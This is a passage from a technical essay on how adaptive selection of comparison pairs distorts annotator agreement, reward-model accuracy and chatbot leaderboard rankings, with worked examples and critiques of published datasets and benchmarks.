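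Each rule leaves some of the model's mistakes unexamined. If the model wrongly predicts a clear winner between two equally good answers that differ only in their use of bullet points, a near-tie rule will rarely select that pair. A large-gap rule would select it and quickly expose the mistake. But if the model misses factual errors and gives a true answer and a false one the same score, a large-gap rule will rarely select them.

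Researchers also evaluate reward models differently. They seldom report SSR and usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which it didn't train on. Zhao and Jun, for instance, split their data at random before selection began. Stretching the rewards can't raise accuracy on these pairs, because the same answer still wins each pair if every reward doubles. Doubling would change the predicted probabilities, however. A real gap of 1 logit would become 2, raising the predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%.

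### What does carry over

Whenever a rule uses the current model's predictions to choose pairs, earlier labels influence which pairs annotators see next. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that they don't, the problem Hamilton and Tawn identified for essay scales. The more elaborate of Zhao and Jun's two algorithms deals with this by sending the chosen pairs to annotators again after the adaptive rounds and fitting the final reward model only to the new labels. The choice of pairs can't depend on those labels, so the confidence guarantee holds, but developers pay for the main rounds of labelling twice. The simpler rule described above skips the relabelling.

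New labels don't make the chosen pairs typical, however. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs in a pool are near ties, and a near-tie rule picks 1,000 pairs, of which 800 are near ties. Near ties rise from 20% of the pool to 80% of the chosen pairs, and relabelling those pairs doesn't change that share. Any average over the labelled set, including annotator agreement and reward-model accuracy, therefore reflects a much harder mix of pairs than the pool contains. If the rule picks pairs with large gaps instead, the average reflects an easier mix. Even an optimal design that ignores the labels has this problem, because it is built to pick unusual pairs.

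Adaptive selection can make different parts of the data unrepresentative, depending on what the software chooses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* labels one pair for every prompt, so the mix of topics stays the same and only the pairing of answers changes. When each prompt comes with a fixed pair, as in Zhao and Jun's experiments, selection can also change the mix of topics. If the software also chooses annotators, as in Liu and colleagues' method, some people will judge far more pairs than others, and the labels may not represent the whole group's preferences.

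## What selection does to annotator agreement

Adaptive pairing of essays raises scale separation reliability (SSR), but choosing informative pairs lowers annotator agreement, because labels carry the most information when a pair divides people most evenly. Published agreement figures can still be too high, usually because developers favoured easy pairs or discarded conflicting labels.

### One minus twice the information

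If two annotators, drawn at random from the same population, each pick the first item with probability p, the earlier formula for their agreement can be rewritten:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is the information in one comparison, this is the same as

agreement = 1 − 2 × information

The relation also holds for averages. If a selection rule raises the average information of the labelled pairs by 0.05, their expected agreement falls by 10 percentage points.

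Two people who guess will agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the software shows the two items in random order, each annotator picks the first item about half the time over the whole set, which makes chance agreement 0.5. Kappa then simplifies to

kappa = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

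| Gap (logits) | Chance that the better item wins | Information | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.224 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.149 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.070 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Kappa depends on whether the answers are in random order. If every pair has a gap of 2.5 logits but the better answer always comes first, raw agreement is still 86%. But each annotator now picks the first answer 92% of the time, so chance agreement is also 86% and kappa is zero. Something similar happened in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use what they know about a person's preferences. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero.

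The earlier pool of 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them near ties, shows how much selection can matter. Suppose the near ties have no gap at all and the other pairs have a gap of 2.5 logits. On a random sample from this pool, two annotators would agree 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. On the 1,000 pairs that the near-tie rule picked, 800 of them near ties, the same annotators would agree 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.14. A developer who saw only the second result might well conclude that the annotators were careless or the instructions unclear.

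### Predicted ties and real ones

The formula uses the real value of p, but the software has only the reward model's prediction of it. Early in a project, a rule that selects near ties picks almost at random, so agreement hardly changes. Agreement should fall later, as the model gets better at finding real near ties. A steady decline in agreement over a project may therefore come from better selection rather than tired annotators.

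Some selection rules don't necessarily lower agreement. People may find a pair easy to judge even when copies of the reward model disagree on it, and optimal design sometimes picks pairs with fairly large gaps.

Reward models also seem to be bad at recognising the pairs that divide people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. When the annotators agreed on a winner, a large public reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning. When most of them called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%. On pairs where annotators preferred opposite responses, the reward models were about as decisive as on pairs where everyone agreed. A near-tie rule that relied on such predictions would miss many disputed pairs, so agreement would fall by less than the formula suggests.

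### Evidence from human labels

A direct test would give the same annotators both randomly chosen and actively selected pairs, and compare their agreement on each. A search found no such test in reward learning, though one may exist. Many experiments on active selection can't provide it because they only simulate the labelling, by looking up labels collected long before. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) criticises this practice for ignoring that items which are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Melikidze and colleagues collected new labels, but from a language model rather than people.

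The closest test uses a task other than preference comparison. In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker had two doctoral students in astrophysics label the same 1,000 randomly chosen sentences from abstracts of radio astronomy papers, marking the names of instruments, celestial objects and spectral features. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models' predictions differed, which was their measure of informativeness, and checked how well the students had agreed on the highest-ranked ones.

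The students agreed less on the sentences that active selection would have picked first. The relationship was weak for individual sentences, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.15 depending on the measure. Most of the disagreements were about where a name began or ended, a problem that doesn't arise when choosing between two answers. By two of the three measures, informative sentences also tended to take longer to label per word. Even so, active selection let a model reach the same accuracy with 38.5% less labelled text.

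Someone could repeat this analysis for preferences without collecting new labels. MultiPref has four labels per pair, and Zhang and colleagues have released the individual annotations. The analysis would only require training a reward model on other data, ranking the MultiPref pairs by each selection rule, and comparing agreement among the top-ranked pairs with agreement in the whole set.

There is slightly more evidence on how agreement varies with the gap. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank long reports that six AI systems had written to answer scientific questions. Two experts judged each set of reports. The researchers converted the rankings into pairwise comparisons and calculated agreement for different groups of systems.

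| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| The best three | 57.0% |
| The best two | 55.3% |

Agreement was much higher when the systems being compared differed clearly in quality, as the formula predicts. Hwang and colleagues also say that comparing close systems lowers agreement, but their agreement figures for the best two and best three systems are no lower than for all six. This may be because the full set already contained many close pairs. System quality is also only a rough guide to the quality gap between any two reports, since a good system sometimes writes a bad report.

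The formula doesn't apply directly to these percentages because the experts could declare a tie. With three possible answers, chance agreement is usually below 50%, so 55.0% is better than it looks. The 55.0% also counts a pair as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for these pairs raises agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% of pairs would bring the total to only 77.5%. Giving full credit for the pairs where one expert called a tie could produce 82.9%.

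### How agreement comes out too high

The simplest way to get high agreement is to choose pairs with large gaps. If its predictions are good, a rule like DeltaUCB gives annotators mostly easy choices. Dropping ties also raises agreement. In the pool above, leaving out the near ties raises it from 79% to 86%. Both figures are correct for the pairs they describe, but it would be a mistake to report 86% as the agreement for the whole pool.

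A worse practice is to drop pairs because the annotators disagreed about them and then calculate agreement from the same labels. Suppose three annotators judge every pair in the pool and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. Agreement among the remaining labels is 100% by construction, but two new annotators judging those pairs would agree about 83% of the time. The increase from 79% before filtering to 83% is real, because the filter removed many of the near ties. The other 17 points come from using the same labels to choose the pairs and to measure agreement.

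*HPSv3* (2025), which scores AI-generated images, used a strict filter of this kind. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in its main dataset, and it was trained only on pairs where their "confidence level" exceeded 95%. If this means the share of votes for the winner, 18 votes out of 19 would fall just short, so every remaining pair was unanimous. Training on clear cases may be sensible, but the votes on those pairs can't be used to measure how often people agree.

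Discarding individual labels is less visible than discarding pairs. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer on a five-point scale. If the first three differed widely on helpfulness, two more people rated the answer, and they kept the three ratings that were closest together. If five people instead voted between two answers, this rule would guarantee perfect agreement even if they voted at random, because at least three of the five votes would always match. A five-point scale makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

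Kappa for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, added reviews, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the closest ratings. These figures don't show how much of that rise came from better annotation. The researchers then dropped about 10% of the samples because the ratings still differed too much, which raised kappa to 0.791 without changing any ratings.

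A later dataset from the same company, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied similar filters to direct comparisons and reached a kappa of 0.890. The researchers credit the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref with all its labels included. They also got 0.389 for HelpSteer2 after putting the disputed samples back, though they had to infer preferences from the differences between ratings, which adds noise. The datasets had different annotators and different pairs, so the contrast doesn't measure the effect of filtering. It does mean that 0.890 and 0.268 are not a fair comparison of how careful the annotators were. (All these kappas count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so they don't follow the simple formula either.)

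Collecting labels until a majority appears also raises agreement. Suppose a developer keeps asking new annotators about a pair until one answer leads by two votes. If every annotator answers by tossing a coin, collection stops after two votes for half the pairs, and the average pair needs four. Averaged over pairs, two randomly chosen votes for the same pair will then match 74% of the time, instead of the correct 50%. This happens because collection stops immediately when the first two votes match, so pairs with perfect agreement are overrepresented. The first two votes alone would match 50% of the time, because the rule can't affect them. Every pair eventually gets a clear winner under this rule, so having one for every pair isn't evidence that people had preferences.

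Developers can select people instead of pairs. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) scored its crowd workers against expert labels, invited back only the most accurate 8%, and reported 73.2% agreement, much higher than in the first round. This figure fairly describes the selected workers, but it is little evidence about the people who will read the messages. Testing workers against expert labels can exclude people with unusual tastes as well as those who guess.

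Agreement can also look too high when researchers infer it from a fitted scale instead of measuring it. A true gap of 1 logit implies that two judges agree 61% of the time. In the GCSE experiment, the ratio of the adaptive scale to the combined one was 3.06. If a scale is stretched that much, the 1-logit gap appears to be 3.06 logits, so the implied agreement rises to 91% and chance-corrected agreement from 0.21 to 0.83. The judges' actual agreement would fall, because the software would pair essays that are closer in quality than it estimates. An estimated gap of 0.67 logits would be a true gap of about 0.22, and two judges would agree 51% of the time instead of 55%. So a single adaptive exercise can lower measured agreement and raise inferred agreement. An overconfident reward model creates the same problem if developers use its probabilities to estimate how often people agree.

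### Noisy annotators and opposed ones

Different populations can produce the same p for a pair. It is one half if everyone picks at random, and also if half the annotators firmly prefer short answers and half firmly prefer long ones, as in the earlier example. Two random people agree 50% of the time in either case, so agreement between people can't distinguish the two.

Asking the same person again can. Let p vary from one annotator to the next, and suppose each person judges the pair twice without remembering the first answer. Then

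agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p across annotators

This follows from the formula that separated reducible from inherent uncertainty, with annotators in place of copies of the model.

| Population | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Half pick the first answer 90% of the time, half pick the second 90% of the time | 50% | 82% |
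| Half always pick the first answer, half always pick the second | 50% | 100% |

People should agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with others, because a variance can't be negative, so repeat judgements set a ceiling on agreement between annotators. If annotators match their own earlier choices 70% of the time, but different annotators reportedly agree on 90% of the same pairs, the higher figure is almost certainly due to filtering or chance.

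Good data on repeat judgments are scarce. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used preference datasets rarely ask the same person about the same answer twice. One recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which compared chatbot answers written with and without access to a user's personal information. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

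The formula predicts this pattern for large and small gaps, but with 46 and 29 repeats the difference could easily be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change and lower all three figures. The choices were still strikingly unstable, given that a language model had screened the pairs for substantial differences. Evidently, two answers can differ a lot in content without one being much better. The researchers then tested their reward model only on "much better" judgements, which left 291 of the 821 that had passed quality checks.

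Each participant judged answers based on their own life, so there was no second person to compare them with. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared people's ratings with their own earlier ratings and with other people's, though the ratings were of how similar two answers were. When people rated a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Ratings by two different people were that close in only 78% to 84% of cases. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between people.

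Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs and similarly concluded that most disagreement about preferences reflects individual taste, not mistakes. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the disputed pairs they classified from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Factual or other errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. But without repeat judgements, they couldn't tell whether annotators who split over a long answer and a short one all had firm tastes about length, or whether some didn't care and picked one anyway.

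Indecision may also contribute to disagreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice while reading were more likely to disagree with others. Annotators who firmly prefer short answers would have little reason to do that.

Repeats can cover just part of a dataset. For *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own initiative, participants answered 20 of the 1,800 scenarios twice, and the researchers gave more weight to those whose answers were more consistent. Unlike weighting people by their agreement with others, this doesn't penalise unusual but stable preferences.

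Checking whether annotators are consistent doesn't show why they disagree, though. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who read the word "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both will give stable answers, so repeating the comparisons can't show whether they want different things from a chatbot or have only understood the instructions differently.

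Removing inconsistent annotators can change the content of the data as well as its noise. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts.

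## What selection does to reward-model accuracy

Query selection can change a reward model's accuracy in two ways. The model learns from different pairs, which can make it better or worse. The developer may also test it on different pairs, which makes the test easier or harder without changing the model. A table of results doesn't distinguish these effects, and the second can be large even for a reward model that makes no mistakes.

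### The best possible score

Suppose a reward model always knows which of two answers more people prefer. If a share p of annotators prefer the first answer, the model matches a single annotator's label with probability

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

No reward model can do better than this on average, unless it has information about who is judging.

A hypothetical pool contains 1,000 pairs. On 500 near ties, 60% of annotators prefer the better answer, and on 500 clear pairs, 95% do. A model that always picks the better answer should match 300 labels on the near ties and 475 on the clear pairs, for an accuracy of 77.5%. If a rule that favors near ties selects 400 of them and 100 clear pairs, the same model scores 67% on the selected pairs and 88% on the 500 left over.

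Two annotators would agree on 71% of the pairs in this pool, which is less than the perfect model's 77.5%. The model does better because it always picks the majority's answer and an individual annotator sometimes doesn't. So a reward model that matches people more often than they match each other isn't necessarily superhuman. If the answers appear in random order, the ceiling always lies between the agreement rate and (1 + √kappa)/2. Kappa is 0.425 here, which puts the ceiling between 71% and 83%. These bounds are useful because developers can measure agreement but can't observe p.

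The ceiling also depends on how many people label each pair. If the test label is the majority vote of five annotators, the perfect model matches it on 68% of the near ties and nearly all of the clear pairs, which comes to 84% of the whole pool. Scores against majority votes are therefore not comparable with scores against single labels.

Estimates of the accuracy ceiling can easily be too high when each pair has only a few votes. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes per pair. It reports a single-rater accuracy of 0.741, calculated as the average share of votes on the majority side. The paper describes this as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the formula includes the rater's own vote. In a 3–2 split, the other four votes are tied for each rater on the winning side, but the formula still counts that rater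 as matching the majority. If all five raters voted by coin toss, the average majority share would be 0.69, although no model could be expected to predict their votes more than half the time.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this circularity for emotion labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. One group's labels determine the ceiling, and the other group's labels determine the model's score. If a model beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the result counts as a sign of a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance.

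Splitting the votes can make the estimate too low, though. Suppose every pair has p = 0.6 and five votes. The true ceiling is 60%, but the average majority share is 70%, and the majority of three raters predicts another rater's vote only 53% of the time.

### How the test pairs change the score

The table shows how the perfect model would score on four test sets from the same pool.

| Test pairs | Perfect model's accuracy |
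|---|---|
| A random sample of the pool | 77.5% |
| A random split of the selected pairs | 67% |
| The pairs left over after selection | 88% |
| The pool pairs on which three annotators all agreed | 94% |

A developer who labels only selected pairs will probably set some of them aside for testing. Even if the split is random and no test pair appears in the training data, the score measures accuracy on the selected pairs, not on the pool. If the selection rule gets better at finding near ties during the project, this score can fall while the reward model improves. A large-gap rule has the opposite effect. If it selected 400 clear pairs and 100 near ties, the perfect model would score 88%.

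Testing on the unselected pairs is easy in simulated studies, where every pair in the pool already has a label, but selection changes how hard those pairs are. The perfect model scores 77.5% on the whole pool, 81% after the near-tie rule has taken 250 pairs, and 88% after 500. The rise looks like learning, even though the model was perfect from the start. With random selection its score would stay at about 77.5%, so a chart would show near-tie selection ahead by more than 10 points when it had no benefit. With large-gap selection the remaining pairs would get harder, and the rule would appear to make the model worse.

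Scoring a reward model on its own training labels is a more familiar mistake, but near-tie selection makes it worse. A large enough model can memorise the labels, including those that go against the majority. It would then score 100% on the 500 selected pairs, where even the perfect model scores 67%. If new annotators judged the same pairs, the memorised choices would match only 60% of their labels, which is the annotator agreement on those pairs. Memorising 500 random pairs would also give 100%, but the memorised choices would match 71% of new labels. Scoring on training labels is the closest parallel to the inflated SSR of essay scales, because the same noisy judgements are used to build the model and to evaluate it.

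Filtering by consensus raises accuracy for much the same reasons that it raises agreement. Suppose three annotators judge every pair in the pool and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they are unanimous. About 429 of the clear pairs remain, but only 140 of the near ties. The easier mix alone would raise the perfect model's score against new single labels from 77.5% to 86%. The model scores 94% against the unanimous votes themselves, because those votes are more often right.

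Cleaner labels are useful for testing whether a reward model recognises clearly better answers, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had a reasonable case for testing only on "much better" judgements. But readers can learn little from such a score about how the model handles near ties, and they can't compare it with a score on unfiltered pairs. *TASTE* suggests reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement among the raters, which would let readers see how the model does on both clear preferences and near ties.

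### Pairs that are hard for one model in particular

Near ties are hard for every reward model because people disagree about them, but other pairs are hard only for models that haven't learned to judge them. A rule that selects pairs by one model's uncertainty picks many that this model hasn't learned to judge, so comparing it with other models on the selected set is unfair.

Suppose reward models A and B take a test of 1,000 pairs with error-free labels. A is unsure about 200 of the pairs.

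| | All 1,000 pairs | The 200 pairs A is unsure about | The other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 70% | about 89% |

A is the better model overall, and B is also less accurate on the 200 pairs than it is on average. But a test on only those pairs would show B ahead by 10 points. Selecting pairs by B's uncertainty instead would exaggerate A's lead.

Xu and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on pairs where its own estimated uncertainty was higher. On the public test set RewardBench, it scored 87.3% on average, while the language model DeepSeek-R1, which they used as a stronger judge, scored 92.3%. Sending the judge only the 9% of pairs with the highest uncertainty raised the average to 89.2%. For so few pairs to add 1.9 points, the judge must have been roughly 20 points more accurate than the reward model on them, compared with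 5 points on the whole benchmark. The judge also took longer on these pairs than on randomly chosen ones, so they were probably harder in general, but much more so for the reward model.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) directly tested the effect on rankings on language-understanding tasks. The researchers used one model at a time to filter out easy examples, then ranked a group of models on what remained. The ranking changed with the filtering model, and the filtered set could be unfairly hard for models that shared a pretrained base with that model. Developers often build reward models from the same few base models, so a test set selected with one Llama-based reward model may also put other Llama-based reward models at a disadvantage.

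The strongest filters also narrowed the gaps between the models' scores. On two of the datasets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could change a model's rank. Near ties also narrow the gaps between reward models' scores. In the 1,000-pair example, if a model picks the better answer in 90% of the pairs instead of 80%, its score rises 9 points on clear pairs but only 2 points on near ties. With 500 test pairs, the standard error of a score is also about 2 points.

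A developer can run into the same problem without comparing different models. Suppose she measures her model's accuracy on each new batch of selected pairs before training on that batch. The selection favors pairs on which the current model has low confidence, so its accuracy on them will tend to be low however good the model becomes.

### Telling a better model from an easier test

Selection may still produce a better reward model. To check, a developer can draw test pairs at random before selection starts, train one model on selected pairs and another on the same number of random pairs, and score both on the same test. The test is equally hard for both, so any difference beyond chance comes from the training data.

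The ceiling helps show how large a gain is. If a reward model reaches 72% accuracy in the example pool with random selection and 75% with active selection, the gain is only 3 points. But no model can exceed 77.5%, so active selection has removed more than half of the avoidable errors. The same improvement would look much bigger on a test set with error-free labels.

A fair comparison of the two models must also account for luck. Training is partly random, so one run of each may differ by chance. If the developer tries many settings for the active rule and reports only the best, the extra attempts make a lucky result more likely.

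### How recent studies test their rules

Zhao and Jun come close to this design, since they split their data at random before selection and include random selection among their baselines. Their 50 runs split the data differently, but each comparison keeps the same annotator label in every run, so averaging over the runs doesn't remove errors that come from the labels.

They also ran a second test that doesn't use labelled pairs. For each of 1,000 prompts kept out of the selection pool, a language model wrote eight answers and the trained reward model picked the best one. Two public reward models then scored the picks. Zhao and Jun's rule beat all five baselines at all three labelling budgets on both models' scores, though some confidence intervals included zero. Because the scoring models are also reward models, they may share some of the trained model's errors, but the selection rule had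 no influence on the test.

Zhou and Biyik measured log-likelihood instead of accuracy. Log-likelihood is higher when a model gives more probability to the choices people make, so it falls if the model is badly overconfident, which accuracy can't detect. Averaged over the whole labelling process, three of the five methods had clearly higher log-likelihood with adaptively selected queries than with random ones. Dropout didn't, and Zhou and Biyik's own method did about equally well with both. They argue for their method mainly on speed and memory use.

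Melikidze and colleagues trained a new reward model on each dataset, starting from a different base model than the ensemble that had chosen the pairs. They scored it on RewardBench 2, an outside benchmark, so the selection rule did not affect the test. This mattered because the rules produced very different data. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, the preferred answer scored an average of 2.8 points higher than the rejected one under DRTS, 2.6 under DeltaUCB, 1.0 under random selection, and only 0.3 under a rule that pairs two strong answers. If they had tested each reward model on a split of its own dataset, the models trained on pairs with large score gaps would have had by far the easiest tests.

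In most of RewardBench 2, a model picks the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 0.25 and the results aren't pairwise accuracies. The starting model scored 0.290. The table shows how much each training set raised that score with random selection, and how far above or below random selection the active rules scored. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 as significant.

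| Source of prompts | Gain with random selection | DeltaUCB compared with random | DRTS compared with random | Most uncertain win probability compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.278 | +0.061 | +0.034 | +0.019 |
| Skywork | 0.223 | +0.039 | +0.033 | +0.021 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | 0.269 | +0.023 | +0.040 | +0.031 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.360 | +0.023 | −0.012 | −0.054 |

DeltaUCB is ahead on all four sets of prompts, which suggests a modest gain. The selection rules had no influence on the benchmark, but the active ones were tuned on it, which weakens this evidence. For each active rule, Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of ensemble settings and kept the one with the best score on RewardBench 2. Random selection doesn't use the ensemble, so it had no such settings to tune.

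They also repeated the experiment with five random seeds for the two large-gap rules, which lets us estimate how much the tuning might matter. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.025 for DRTS and 0.011 for DeltaUCB. If all 12 combinations were equally good, the best of 12 runs would beat the average run by about 1.6 standard deviations. That is 0.04 for DRTS, more than its lead on the UltraFeedback prompts, and 0.02 for DeltaUCB, about a third of its lead.

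Averaged over the five seeds, the gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random selection. DeltaUCB's main result of 0.339 is about five standard deviations above its average, too far for the choice of seed to explain, so the repeated runs may have used different settings. Either way, it is hard to tell from the UltraFeedback prompts whether active selection improved the reward model.

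The results on the other prompt sets are better evidence for DeltaUCB if the tuning was done only on UltraFeedback, as it seems to have been, but each comes from a single run. Changing the prompts also made more difference than switching from random selection to DeltaUCB. With random selection, the gain ranged from 0.223 to 0.360 across prompt sets.

The gains from fine-tuning are much better supported. Over five seeds, they averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, with a standard deviation of 0.006, compared with 0.046 for one run with random selection. The same selected pairs clearly helped to fine-tune a language model but may have done little for a reward model.

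Even for fine-tuning, active selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a rule that selects prompts on which the language model is uncertain, then filters pairs by the difference in reward. With the same labelling budget for both, random selection was hard to beat, possibly because the language model being trained wrote the candidate answers, so even random pairs were relevant to what it needed to learn.

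*RewardUQ* compares uncertainty estimates but never uses them to choose pairs, so it has no comparison with random selection. The researchers tuned every method on about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback and reported results on RewardBench, so they didn't choose settings by looking at the test results. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method.

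However, the score *RewardUQ* uses to rank the methods has a problem with noisy labels. A prediction counts as confident if the margins of error of the two rewards don't overlap. Confident predictions raise the score if they match the label and lower it if they don't. Suppose two reward models both always pick the better answer in the 1,000-pair pool. The first has nothing left to learn and is confident about every pair, while the second is still unsure about all the near ties. With the paper's weights, the first model scores 0.35 and the second 0.51.

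The model that has learned more scores lower because 40% of the near-tie labels go against the majority, and the formula counts each one as a confident mistake. A method can therefore score well by treating inherent uncertainty as if more data would reduce it, which is the confusion that active selection must avoid. The problem would be much smaller on a benchmark with clean labels, and the filtered version of RewardBench that the researchers used may be clean enough.

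### What an outside benchmark measures

A fixed benchmark tests every reward model on the same pairs, which are chosen without using any of the selection rules under test. This removes the bias from testing on the pairs a rule selected or on the ones it left out. But the benchmark's mix of prompts, answers and judges may be quite different from the one a developer cares about.

Xu and colleagues' reward model scored 79% on validation pairs from the same dataset as its training pairs, 87% on one benchmark, RewardBench, and 68% on another, RM-Bench, which deliberately includes answers whose style conflicts with their content. On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons the model scored 45%, worse than guessing, and on its easiest it scored 87%. None of these results involves active selection. Because the same model's scores vary this much, a developer can't tell from one benchmark how well it will do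 on her own users' questions.

A benchmark of clear pairs can also hide a difference between two models. If one reward model is perfect and another is perfect on clear pairs but guesses on near ties, both score 95% on the clear pairs in the example pool, but the first scores 77.5% on the whole pool and the second 72.5%. A near-tie rule that taught the second model to judge close pairs would not raise its benchmark score.

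High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reward model is useful. Melikidze and colleagues chose a language model that scored 0.744 on RewardBench 2 as their judge, although the leading reward model scored 0.839. In early experiments they had used that reward model's scores as labels, and the language models fine-tuned on those labels were significantly worse.

A developer can measure a reward model's accuracy on her own pool most directly by testing it on a random sample of that pool, drawn before selection and never used for training or tuning. If she has only selected pairs, she can still reweight them to estimate the model's 77.5% accuracy on the full pool, as long as every pair in the pool had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

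## Leaderboards that choose which models to compare

A leaderboard of language models is much closer to an essay scale than a reward model is. People vote between two models' answers, and software fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, giving each language model one scale value. The best-known leaderboard opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, votes between answers from two unnamed models, and then learns their names. The operators decide which models to compare, and have sometimes used earlier votes to choose them.

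### The sampling rule of 2024

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, say they had concentrated votes on models of similar strength because those pairs were the most uncertain. They then proposed a more precise rule. It makes a pair's chance of selection proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate:

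selection probability ∝ s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and s is the estimated standard deviation of its results.

Vote counts matter more in this rule than closeness. If s were the standard deviation of a single vote, a pair with 100 votes would be about eight times as likely to be chosen as an equally close pair with 400. With equal vote counts, an evenly matched pair would be only 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as a pair in which one model wins 90% of the time, which adaptive essay software would hardly ever choose.

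In simulations based on the site's data, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule to estimate win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate Bradley-Terry scores.

When fitting the scores, Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair, so that all pairs count equally on average. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe people's preferences exactly, an unweighted fit gives more influence to the pairs compared most often. Two sampling rules can then produce different rankings from the same preferences, even with unlimited votes.

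Suppose model A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. No set of scale values fits all three results. If every pair gets the same number of votes, B ranks first, because it wins 62.5% of its comparisons and A wins 57.5%. If A is compared with B more than twice as often as either is compared with C, A ranks first. Weighting the votes so that each pair counts equally puts B first under both schedules.

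### How Arena samples and weights votes in 2026

The site seems to have moved away from the 2024 rule. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) concluded that the site didn't appear to follow the rule in practice. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that public models typically have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments such as extra sampling for new or leading models. The operators had earlier justified such adjustments by saying that users want to see the best models and that new models need votes quickly. The later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows adjustments for user experience but no longer gives these examples. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the exact schedule.

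According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two randomly sampled models. Votes from these comparisons have counted towards the leaderboards since May. They were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

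In July 2025 the site also began weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often similar comparisons appear. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the rankings. According to Arena's policy, the weighting keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site sets. That is a fair description for models A, B and C if every pair has plenty of votes.

Weighting doesn't prevent stretching, though. In the earlier tournament of eight identical essays, each pair that met did so only once, so weighting by frequency would give all twelve results the same weight and leave the stretched scale unchanged.

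### Thousands of votes instead of fourteen

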